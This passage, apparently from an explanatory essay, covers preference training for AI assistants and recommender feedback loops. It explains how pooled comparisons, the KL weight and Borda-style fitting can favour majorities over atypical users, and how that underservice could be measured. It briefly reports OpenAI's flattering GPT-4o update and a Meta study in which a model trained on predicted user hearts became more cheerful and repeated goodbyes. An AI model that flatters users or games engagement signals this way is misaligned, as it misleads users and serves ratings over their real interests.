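If both answers in every pair are equally secular, the first bracket is always zero and $a$ drops out. The data are then equally consistent with a strong preference for religious answers and a strong dislike of them. Hiring more raters, or more religious ones, would not help distinguish the two.

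Real models come fairly close to this. Averaged across the 21 models, only 15% of four-answer sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented answer. If each answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and only about 8% of pairs would contrast a traditional answer with another kind.

To see what training can learn from such sets, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and had a GPT-4o judge always choose the answer closest to one target value. This simulates raters who all hold that value. They then trained Llama models on the choices and measured how often the same judge found the trained model's answers closer to the target than the original model's. A result of 50% means no change. These are the figures for the 70-billion-parameter model after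 supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

| Target value | Answers sampled from one model | Answers sampled from 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Traditional values had a support rate of 100% here, but training on ordinary samples barely moved the model towards them. Using 21 models as the source hardly helped, because they tend to write the same kinds of answer. Asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" worked, giving the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. This is called negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The exact percentages deserve some caution because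 the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, but all three sources of answers had that same judge.

The model could write traditional answers when asked, but its usual samples included too few of them for the judge to choose from. Majority rule cannot explain the failure, because the experiment had no majority that could overrule anyone. Zhang and colleagues then used the diverse sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can use the dataset to study who disagrees with whom.

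### Does feedback return to the system?

Recommenders have a problem of the same kind, and in their case it can grow over time, because their suggestions shape the choices they later learn from. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of this feedback loop on the MovieLens 1M film ratings with three algorithms. In each round simulated users accepted some of their recommendations, which then became part of their records. If the data hold $|D|$ ratings and the system adds $K$ films that are on average more popular by $\theta$, average popularity in the data rises by

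$$\frac{K\theta}{|D| + K}$$

One new film for each of the 6,040 users would add only 0.6% of $\theta$ in a round, but the next round starts from the higher average. Recommendations became more popular and less varied under all three algorithms. Women had supplied a quarter of the ratings. Their records drifted further from their starting point than men's did, and moved towards the population average. This result is partly built into the simulation, because its users accept films according to their position in the list, whatever their own taste, while real people can ignore a bad recommendation.

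An earlier simulation study, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), found that the feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike, and that the users who lost the most utility were those whose behaviour became most uniform. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why a system may not correct itself. If people choose things partly because they are popular, a recommender that treats choices as a sign of quality will keep promoting inferior items, and more data of the same kind may never separate quality from popularity. To separate them, the recommender has to explore by sometimes showing items it would not otherwise pick. When training an assistant, asking the model for answers that reflect diverse values, so that people can compare them, serves much the same purpose.

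Assistants could have such a loop even if users rated nothing, because the current model often writes the answers that raters compare. If it writes B one time in ten and A otherwise, 18% of pairs contrast A with B. If a round of training cuts B to one in a hundred, only 2% of pairs in the next round contrast the two, so raters have far fewer chances to reverse the change. This effect follows from the procedure, but its size in practice depends on how often developers collect new comparisons and where they get the answers.

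Training an assistant resembles training a recommender more closely when it uses users' own ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the flattering update, describes thumbs ratings as part of how the company teaches its models. When deciding which models to release, OpenAI also looks at aggregate data on these ratings, users' choices between two answers, and usage patterns. An update that most users liked would do well on these measures even if a few found it worse.

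The Meta study by Han and colleagues is the most detailed public account of training on user feedback. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

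Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one, from roughly 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The answers became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye, since users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% at the higher weight, and in some conversations the model said it turn after turn.

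Selection bias returns in full here. The reward model learns from the one message in a thousand that somebody chose to mark, and people who never use hearts count only as not having given one, however many there are. Han and colleagues did not report results by users' values, so we can't tell whether people like Daniel gained or lost. They also didn't collect new hearts from the altered model and train on those, which would be needed to show a self-reinforcing loop. The conditions for one exist, because messages with "bye" were already twice as likely as others to get a heart.

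### What each system knows about its user

A recommender with Daniel's record can offer him things that Karin never sees. A standard reward model would score the same answer to the same question identically for both of them. In that respect it is closer to the film study's crude baseline, which recommended the most popular films to everyone, than to collaborative filtering, although it sets a separate standard for each question. On this point the recommender evidence may understate the problem, since the systems that served niche users worse were at least designed to tell users apart.

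Users can, however, tell an assistant what they value. If Daniel adds that he believes his first duty is to his parents, the assistant can then write B. Raters who would pick A themselves may well mark B as the better reply to someone who has said this, and the reward model can learn that judgment because its input includes the question. A film fan with rare tastes and no similar users cannot correct a collaborative filter this way. The assistant also needs no record of past choices to adapt to Daniel, so it avoids the shortage of data that confounds much of the recommender evidence. But Daniel has to notice that something is missing and know how to ask for it.

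### A language model trained on a recommender's scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) joined the two fields in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to recommend products. The model read up to 20 of a customer's past items and generated the identifier of the next one. The researchers first gave it supervised training on real Amazon purchase histories, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed 16 products for each history and training favoured those with the highest scores. A separate collaborative-filtering model produced the scores and took the customer's history into account, so the reward was personalised.

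The model still began to recommend the same products to more people. On the Beauty dataset, which has 15,750 test users and 7,819 products, the number of different products ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. Accuracy hardly changed. The customer's real next item was in the top ten for 8.51% of users before and 8.43% after. With random rewards, the number of different first-ranked products was 1,313, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the drop. The scoring model's own rankings were more varied, with 3,407 different products in first place.

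To find the cause, Li and colleagues split the score $r(u,i)$ of item $i$ for user $u$ into two parts:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

Here $m(i)$ is the item's average score across many users' histories, and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is how far this user's score differs from that average. They trained the model on each part alone. The table gives three-run averages for Beauty and a second dataset, Sports. "Mid-popularity" covers users whose real next item was between the 20th and 80th percentiles of popularity.

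| Reward | Beauty: different first items | Beauty: hit rate, all users | Beauty: hit rate, mid-popularity | Sports: different first items | Sports: hit rate, all users | Sports: hit rate, mid-popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 8.51% | 3.46% | 840 | 4.73% | 1.23% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.43% | 3.15% | 169 | 4.18% | 0.54% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.18% | not reported | 15 | 3.06% | not reported |
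| Item average removed | 1,830 | 8.13% | 3.92% | 699 | 4.33% | 1.14% |

Training on the full score reduced hits for mid-popularity users by 9% on Beauty and 56% on Sports. With a second way of encoding the products, the reductions were between those two figures. On Beauty, the loss was almost invisible in the average for all users. Making the KL penalty ten times stronger did little to preserve variety.

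Removing the item average brought variety back, but it can also lead the recommender to pick an item the user likes less. Suppose a shampoo scores 9 for Karin and 6 for Daniel, and a soap scores 3 for Karin and 5 for Daniel. The averages are 7.5 and 4. After subtraction, Daniel's scores are −1.5 for the shampoo and +1 for the soap, so he gets the soap although he would rather have the shampoo. Some items have high averages because they suit nearly everyone, which may partly explain why removing the average slightly lowered overall accuracy on Beauty, to below where it had started. Another version, which also rescales each item's remaining scores, did better on Sports, with 1,652 different first items and a hit rate of 4.64%. Both versions need an average score for every item in a fixed catalogue, so it isn't obvious how to apply them to answers that an assistant writes from scratch.

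For assistants, the most useful result is that a model can become less personal even when its reward is personalised. Giving the reward model information about the user may therefore not be enough if the part of the score that everyone shares dominates training. A standard reward model has no user-specific part, but comparing it to the item-average reward, which left only 32 products, would exaggerate the danger. The prompt in this experiment contained only the customer's history, so the item average ignored all of it. An assistant's reward model does take the question into account, so the comparable risk is that people who ask the same question get the same kind of answer.

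The drop in variety also appeared with two other language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, where it was 23% to 41% on Beauty. These models are still tiny, and they only choose product codes, so users can't ask them to take their religion into account. The mid-popularity group also consists of people whose next purchase was a moderately popular item, and many of them may have ordinary tastes. The experiment identifies a mechanism and shows that average accuracy may not reveal it, but it doesn't show how strongly the same mechanism acts on a large assistant that writes whole answers.

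## When does pooling everyone's comparisons favour the majority?

Suppose that, of two answers to Daniel's question, 80% of raters prefer A and 20% prefer B, and that the reference model writes the two equally often. Preference training on these comparisons can produce a model that writes B one time in five or one that writes it about one time in a million, depending only on the weight of the KL penalty.

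### From four to one to a million to one

Fitting the reward model does no harm here. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted chance of a choice equals the share of raters who made it, so the fitted scores satisfy $\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = 0.8$. The gap between them is

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The majority gains in the next step, because the optimal assistant divides this gap by the KL weight $\beta$ before exponentiating it:

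$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta} = 1 \times 4^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the odds stay at four to one. With $\beta = 0.1$ they are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 to one.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the general formula. With two answers, $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to $p(y)$, the share of raters who prefer $y$, so the optimal assistant is

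$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

They report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. The formula also applies to DPO. The table shows how often the trained model writes A if the reference model is equally likely to write either response.

| Raters who prefer A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
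|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A similar formula holds for more than two answers if a single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the pooled choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the four answers equal probability, the trained assistant would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

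These figures describe the exact optimum, which a training run that stops early does not reach. Sharpening can be useful. If the 20% who chose B had made mistakes, an assistant that always writes A would be better. Slocum and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's older dataset, where much of the disagreement between raters is probably noise. But sharpening suppresses Daniel's settled view as strongly as it suppresses mistakes.

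Keeping the 80:20 split would not serve Daniel well either. He would get B one time in five, and so would Karin, who wants A. Overall, users would get the answer they prefer 68% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). Always writing A raises that figure to 80% but lowers Daniel's from 20% to zero, so sharpening helps the average user and widens the gap between Karin and Daniel.

### The reference model's own leanings

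A real reference model is rarely even. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work out what happens when it already leans towards one answer. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model's chance of writing A rather than B is

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)\,p(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A)\,p(A) + p_{\text{ref}}(B)\,p(B)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's own split between the two. If the reference model writes A 99% of the time, the trained model writes it 99.7% of the time. B falls to a quarter of one per cent, although a fifth of raters want it and $\beta$ has the value that preserved their split before. If the reference model never writes B, no number of votes for B can bring it back. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, meaning that training virtually disregards a minority's preferences.

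The reference model's leaning can also work against the majority. A reference model that writes B 99% of the time still writes it 96% of the time after training with $\beta = 1$, even if 80% of raters prefer the other answer. The model writes the majority's answer more often than B only if $\beta$ is below about 0.3. A weak penalty amplifies the majority among raters, while a strong one preserves the reference model's behaviour. Xiao and colleagues show that with no penalty, the model would always write the highest-scoring answer, even if raters had split 51 to 49.

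They looked for collapse in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, the model wrote two answers, and they compared the reference model's probabilities for the two with the reward model's preference between them. The reference model's split was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. After standard training, they measured the KL divergence between the assistant's split and the reward model's, which is zero for a perfect match. It was 2.23 for Llama with $\beta = 1$ and 1.16 for OPT with $\beta = 0.1$. An assistant that always favoured one answer would get 2.23 if the reward model gave that answer only an 11% chance. A training variant designed to match the reward model's preferences reduced the divergences to 1.57 and 0.68.

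This is good evidence that the reference model's probabilities persist through training, but weak evidence that minority views disappear. Xiao and colleagues suspect that much of the imbalance comes from length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the longer of two answers is usually far less likely to appear exactly as written. An assistant can express the same opinion in many ways, so we can infer little about how often the opinion appears from the tiny probability of one wording.

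### When there are more than two answers

With two answers, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher score. With more, the reward model has to combine results from many different pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled Bradley–Terry fitting then ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For a set of $m$ answers, the Borda count of $y$ is

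$$BC(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the chance that a randomly drawn rater picks $y$ over $y'$. It is the average chance of winning a comparison. The theorem states that $r(y_1) > r(y_2)$ exactly when $BC(y_1) > BC(y_2)$. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that is free to give each answer any score. Raters can disagree in any way they like.

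An answer gains as much from beating a bad answer as from beating its closest rival, so a majority's favourite can lose. Suppose 55% of raters rank A first, B second and C last, while 45% rank B first, C second and A last. A beats both B and C in 55% of comparisons. But B beats C every time, so B wins with a Borda count of 0.65 to A's 0.53, although A would win if C were not in the data. (Each count includes the answer's tie with itself.)

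*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and shows that compromise answers can win in the same way. In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average score of 1.33 across the three groups, while medium ones average 1. Yet medium length has the highest Borda count, though it wins only 50.3% of comparisons against either rival. This is the kind of mediocre compromise that Gârbacea describes.

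The ranking also depends on which answers the raters saw. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups favour different answers, and a third answer is neither group's favourite. Raising that third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. They also found that, for a Pew survey question asking 5,101 Americans whether they would consider buying an electric car, a modest change in how often each response was compared changed the winner. For Daniel, the range of answers that models write affects both whether B gets into a pair and how B ranks once it is there.

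### The limit for a distinct group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how well a single reward model can serve one particular group. They compare the trained assistant with the assistant that would be optimal for group $u$ alone, judging both by that group's own reward and subtracting the KL penalty. The difference is the group's alignment gap, and their theorem gives a minimum for it:

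$$\text{gap}_u \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - w_u)}{F^2}$$

Here $w_u$ is the group's share of the comparisons, and $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. $F$ is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and $L$ is a constant from the proof.

The result assumes that people fall into a finite number of groups, each with its own reward function, and that the fitted reward reproduces the pooled choices. It also applies only to a group whose choices differ from some other group's more than any third group's do. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between their choices, so it is the same for both and only $1 - w_u$ differs. In the 80:20 example, this factor is 0.8 for people like Daniel and 0.2 for people like Karin, so the minimum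 gap is four times as large for the minority.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It rules out a perfect fit for all groups at once, but it doesn't show that any group is badly served, because the minimum gap could be very small. It also doesn't establish how far the actual gap exceeds that minimum.

They illustrate the theorem with an experiment on film reviews. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive text and did not care about length, while a minority wanted concise text and did not care about tone. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. This is more worrying than the 80:20 example because short, positive text could have satisfied everyone. The theory above doesn't fully explain the result, because if the majority chose at random on length, the minority's choices should have made the model favour concise text. The experiment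 also concerns style rather than values.

### When a minority wins

The 80:20 example treats every preference as equally firm. Suppose instead that 60% of raters lean slightly towards A and choose it 55% of the time, while 40% strongly want B and choose A only 5% of the time. A wins

$$0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.35$$

of the comparisons, so the reward model gives B the higher score. Now let the same people choose without noise, so that everyone always picks the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. A then wins 60% of comparisons.

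| | Noisy choices | Choices without noise |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% who lean to A choose it | 55% of the time | always |
| The 40% who want B choose A | 5% of the time | never |
| A's share of all comparisons | 35% | 60% |
| Trained model writes A ($\beta = 0.1$, even reference) | 0.2% of the time | 98% of the time |

Nobody's preferences changed between the two columns. Noise in the comparisons reflects how strongly people feel, because under the Bradley–Terry model people with weak preferences choose almost at random, and their choices partly cancel out. Using more careful raters, or averaging each person's repeated judgements into one verdict, would remove this information, and the majority's preferred option would win.

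Strong preferences help a minority only up to a point, because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. If 40% of raters always pick B, B wins only if the others pick A less than 83% of the time. That threshold falls to 62.5% for a group of 20% and to 56% for a group of 10%. A small minority can therefore win only on questions where most other people are close to indifferent.

Past that limit, a minority's losses no longer affect the scores. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% slightly prefer one answer and 30% strongly prefer the other. If A is worth 1 point more than B to each person in the larger group and 10 points less to each person in the smaller one, the larger group picks A 73% of the time and the smaller group almost never does. A therefore wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though people would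 be 2.3 points better off on average with B. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which an assistant gives advice on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training removes the information, which helps the majority a little and badly hurts the students who needed it.

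The same 51% could come from a population in which everyone marginally prefers A. A developer cannot tell the two populations apart from pooled comparisons, even though A is the better answer for one and much worse for the other. Shirali and colleagues conclude that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect. The developer would need to know something about the raters, such as which comparisons came from the same person.

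Aouad and colleagues also calculated how much each user influences the fitted scores, assuming that scores depend linearly on an answer's features and that the differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution. The result is an average of users' preferences weighted by how variable their choices are, so undecided users count for more than they should and decided users for less. Under these assumptions, a user's weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of their preference, so a decided user's influence levels off but does not vanish. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that training ignores the most decided users altogether in the limit.

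### Does pooling serve the average user?

If strength of preference goes missing, pooling may fail even the average user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best average utility that a permitted model could achieve}}{\text{average utility under the trained model}}$$

Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all possible populations. A value of 1 means the method always does as well as possible for the average user, and a value of 2 means that in the worst case the average user gets half the utility they could have had. Each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability $\sigma(\gamma[u(A) - u(B)])$. A larger $\gamma$ makes users more likely to choose the answer with the higher utility. Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\gamma$, but their $\beta$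 is not the KL weight. With $\gamma = 5$, someone who gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0 picks A 99% of the time.

They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons across the population. Unlike RLHF, it doesn't give each answer a single score. The results below are for unlimited data.

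| Method | Free to move away from the reference model | Must stay within a set KL divergence of it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\gamma$, at most of order $\gamma^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\gamma$; unbounded for some ways of pairing answers |
| Nash learning | about $\gamma/2$ | about $\gamma/2$ |

With one comparison per user, no method has a better guarantee than Nash learning. That guarantee is exactly $\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$, which is 1.08 for $\gamma = 1$ and 2.53 for $\gamma = 5$. It gets worse as $\gamma$ rises because, as the 60:40 example showed, choices with little noise reveal little about how much people care.

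In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth of RLHF's distortion to a mismatch between the source of the answers that raters compare and the reference model used in the KL penalty. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, so that no answer's score can become extreme. Let $\Delta$ be an upper bound on the log-ratio of the probabilities that the answer source and the reference model give an answer. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\gamma\Delta$. When the two are identical, distortion is of order $\gamma$, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. The paper's conference summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

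The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues show how badly RLHF can do with an unfavourable source of answers, while Oko and colleagues show that it does reasonably well with a favourable one. The standard sequence is the favourable case, because the reference model writes the answers for comparison. Developers depart from it when they reuse comparisons of other models' answers, or when they ask for diverse answers so that raters see B at all. The resulting harm is modest because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between B's share of the compared answers and its share of what the reference model writes. If those shares are 25% and 4%, the logarithm is 1.8, and for a hundredfold ratio it would be 4.6. I find the reply convincing as a defence of RLHF for the average user, at least where developers control the source of the answers.

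The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues is designed to recover the average preference by changing how the reward model is trained. Standard training fits scores to the exact share of raters who chose each answer. The sign estimator instead finds scores that put the chosen answer ahead in as many comparisons as possible. An answer chosen by 95% of raters therefore only has to score higher than its alternative, and the size of its majority does not distort scores elsewhere. The method gives the same ranking as the population's average utility if users' deviations from that average are symmetric, meaning a deviation of any size towards one answer is as common as an equal deviation towards the other.

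Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people modelled on real ones, without imposing the symmetry assumption. The share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the average preference fell from 12% to 8%. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions than standard fitting on real human-feedback datasets. But an intense minority facing a mild majority clearly violates the symmetry assumption. In the 70:30 example, where A wins 51% of comparisons, the sign estimator would rank A first, just as standard fitting does. It corrects distortions that arise when one set of scores has to fit many pairs, but it can't recover how strongly people feel if the comparisons didn't record it.

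### A good average with a badly served minority

Maximising average utility would not protect Daniel. In the 80:20 example, if everyone gives their preferred answer a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0, an assistant that always writes A has an average utility of 0.8. No fixed mix of the two answers does better, so its distortion is exactly 1, the best possible score for an assistant that treats everyone alike. Yet Karin's utility is 1 and Daniel's is 0. Nash learning, if free to move away from the reference model, also produces an assistant that always writes A, because A beats any mix that includes B.

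Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups. They measured the consequences using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers used other people's ratings to test how well the result suited six overlapping groups. One group included everybody, and the others were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they divided the utility of the best fixed mix for that group by the utility the group actually received.

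Pooled training with Nash learning raised average utility compared with an untrained, even mix of the four coffees, but it left several subgroups worse off than the even mix did. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under the even mix. A method that uses each person's group memberships lowered the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08.

The losses are small, and they concern coffee. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. Comparing demographic groups is also a poor way to find people like Daniel. A second experiment, with synthetic ratings, had a different outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were factually wrong. The worst group's distortion fell from 1.74 with an even mix to 1.36 after Nash learning. Almost no persona preferred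 the wrong answers, so pooled training could steer away from them with little loss to anyone.

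## How could underservice be measured?

To find out whether an assistant underserves people like Daniel, researchers need to measure how unusual each user's preferences are and how far the assistant's answers to that user fall short of the best the same model could write.

### Scoring how unusual someone is

Researchers can begin by showing many people the same pairs of answers and recording their choices. They should use different pairs to judge the assistant, because otherwise one mistaken choice could make a user look both more unusual and worse served.

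The simplest measure of a person's typicality is how often they agree with the majority, but it ignores the size of each majority. Someone who takes the minority side on ten questions that each split 55 to 45 would score zero, even though 45% of people share each of those choices.

Support rate takes the size into account. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, a paper on making personalised reward models fairer, define it for user $u$ as

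$$\text{Supp}(u) = \frac{1}{N_u(|U|-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N_u} \sum_{v \neq u} A_v^{(u,i)}$$

where $N_u$ is the number of pairs that $u$ judged, $|U|$ is the number of users, and $A_v^{(u,i)}$ is 1 if user $v$ would make the same choice as $u$ on pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. It is the average share of other people who would choose as $u$ did. The person in the last example gets 45%, and someone who always takes the larger side gets 55%. Zhao and colleagues simulated their users, so they could look up what everyone would choose. With real people, researchers can count only those who judged the pair, and these should be the raters whose choices trained the model (or people very like them).

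Pan and colleagues measured how mainstream a recommender's user is by the user's average similarity to everyone else. The equivalent for comparisons is the share of pairs on which the user agrees with another person, averaged over all the other people. If everyone judges the same pairs, this equals the support rate. Neither measure shows whether anyone shares the user's overall outlook. Daniel could have a support rate of 20% because a fifth of people share his whole outlook, or because a different fifth agrees with him on each question. The difference matters because training can learn an outlook that a fifth of raters share, but can hardly learn one that only a single person holds. One of the definitions of a mainstream user that Li compared addresses this by checking whether a user has enough close neighbours.

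All of these scores can also hide differences over values when most questions are about other things. Suppose every question splits users 80 to 20. Karin is always in the larger group, while Daniel is in the smaller group on one question in ten, always a question about values. His support rate is 74% and hers is 80%, so they look nearly alike. Researchers should therefore score questions about values separately from questions about spreadsheets or style.

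A random sample will contain few people with rare values, so a study should seek them out. People chosen for extreme scores usually score closer to the average when measured again, because extreme scores are partly luck. Their final scores should therefore come from new comparison pairs that weren't used to select them.

### Measuring each user's shortfall

Each user then supplies questions they have asked an assistant and rates several unlabeled answers to each, shown in random order. One answer comes from the reference model, one from the same model after preference training, and another from the trained model given the user's own description of their values. The shortfall is the rating of the best version minus the rating of the trained model's answer without the description.

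An experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that most of this is practical. In it, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one from a model that had notes about them and one from the same model without the notes. When the model was told to use the notes where relevant, people preferred the answer with notes 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and called the rest about equal. When it was told to use the notes as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The notes covered facts and recent events as well as preferences, so the experiment didn't test the effect of telling a model someone's values. Still, it shows that we can't assume the informed answer is the best one, so we should calculate the shortfall using whichever version the user rates highest.

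For each person, the researchers also chose the 15 questions out of 100 on which the notes made the most difference. That is sensible for learning what people like, but it can't show how often the difference matters. A study of underservice should include a random sample of each user's questions, along with answers from a model with somebody else's values. If Daniel likes those answers as much as the ones written for him, he may be responding to length or extra detail.

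AI judges would be cheaper than users, but they did poorly in the same experiment. A language model with access to the notes predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and the AI judges were much more likely than people to choose answers that used the notes.

Picking the best of several ratings creates a bias. Suppose three answers are equally good for a user, whose ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the three ratings will be about 0.85 points too high on average, so the user appears to have a shortfall of 0.85 points when the true shortfall is zero. More erratic ratings produce a larger false shortfall. Researchers can avoid this by using one round of ratings to pick the best answer and another to measure the shortfall.

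With both measurements in hand, researchers can fit a straight line:

$$\text{shortfall}_u = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{atypicality}_u + \text{error}_u$$

Here atypicality is 1 minus the support rate. A positive $b_1$ means the assistant underserves atypical users. Fitting the same line to the reference model's shortfalls shows how much of the gap existed before preference training.

### An example in which everyone gains

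The ratings below are invented. Atypicality is the share of other people who would choose differently, and "best" is the highest-rated version.

| User | Atypicality | Before training | After training | Best | Shortfall before | Shortfall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 20% | 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana | 30% | 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Tomas | 40% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Mei | 50% | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
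| Daniel | 60% | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Before training, $b_1$ is 3, so each additional ten percentage points of atypicality is associated with 0.3 points more shortfall. After training, $b_1$ is 8, so the same increase is associated with 0.8 points more shortfall. Everyone is better off, but Karin has gained 3 points and Daniel only 1.

These ratings would support the claim of unequal gain and count against the claim of absolute loss. They don't measure sameness, because nobody compared the answers with one another. Preference training accounts for only part of the final slope of 0.8, since the slope was already 0.3 before that training.

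### A gap that follows from the definition

Testing whether a pooled reward model predicts people's choices is much easier than collecting ratings from users, but it doesn't measure how well the assistant serves them. If the model predicts the majority's choice perfectly, its accuracy for each person equals how often that person sides with the majority, such as 90% for one person and 60% for another. A plot of accuracy against agreement with the majority would then be a straight line with a slope of exactly 1, whatever the assistant does for its users. Testing on fresh pairs doesn't help, because Daniel's disagreement with the majority is stable and carries over to them.

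Low accuracy for people defined by disagreeing with the pool therefore confirms only that they disagree with it. A result is informative when it could have come out otherwise. A personalised reward model uses information about Daniel and could in principle predict his preferences as well as Karin's, so a gap in its accuracy between them would be informative. Users' ratings of answers are informative too, because Daniel prefers B but might rate A only slightly lower, or the assistant might infer his priorities from how he words the question.

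### Careless or atypical?

People who choose without reading the answers also disagree with the majority. *More than just noise*, a paper on survey data, calls this careless responding. Repeating the questions can reveal it. In the memory experiment, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 (68%).

Suppose each person has a true preference in every pair, reports the wrong one with probability $e$, and makes errors independently on the two occasions. The two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong:

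$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.68$$

Expanding and rearranging gives

$$e^2 - e + 0.16 = 0, \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.64}}{2} = 0.2$$

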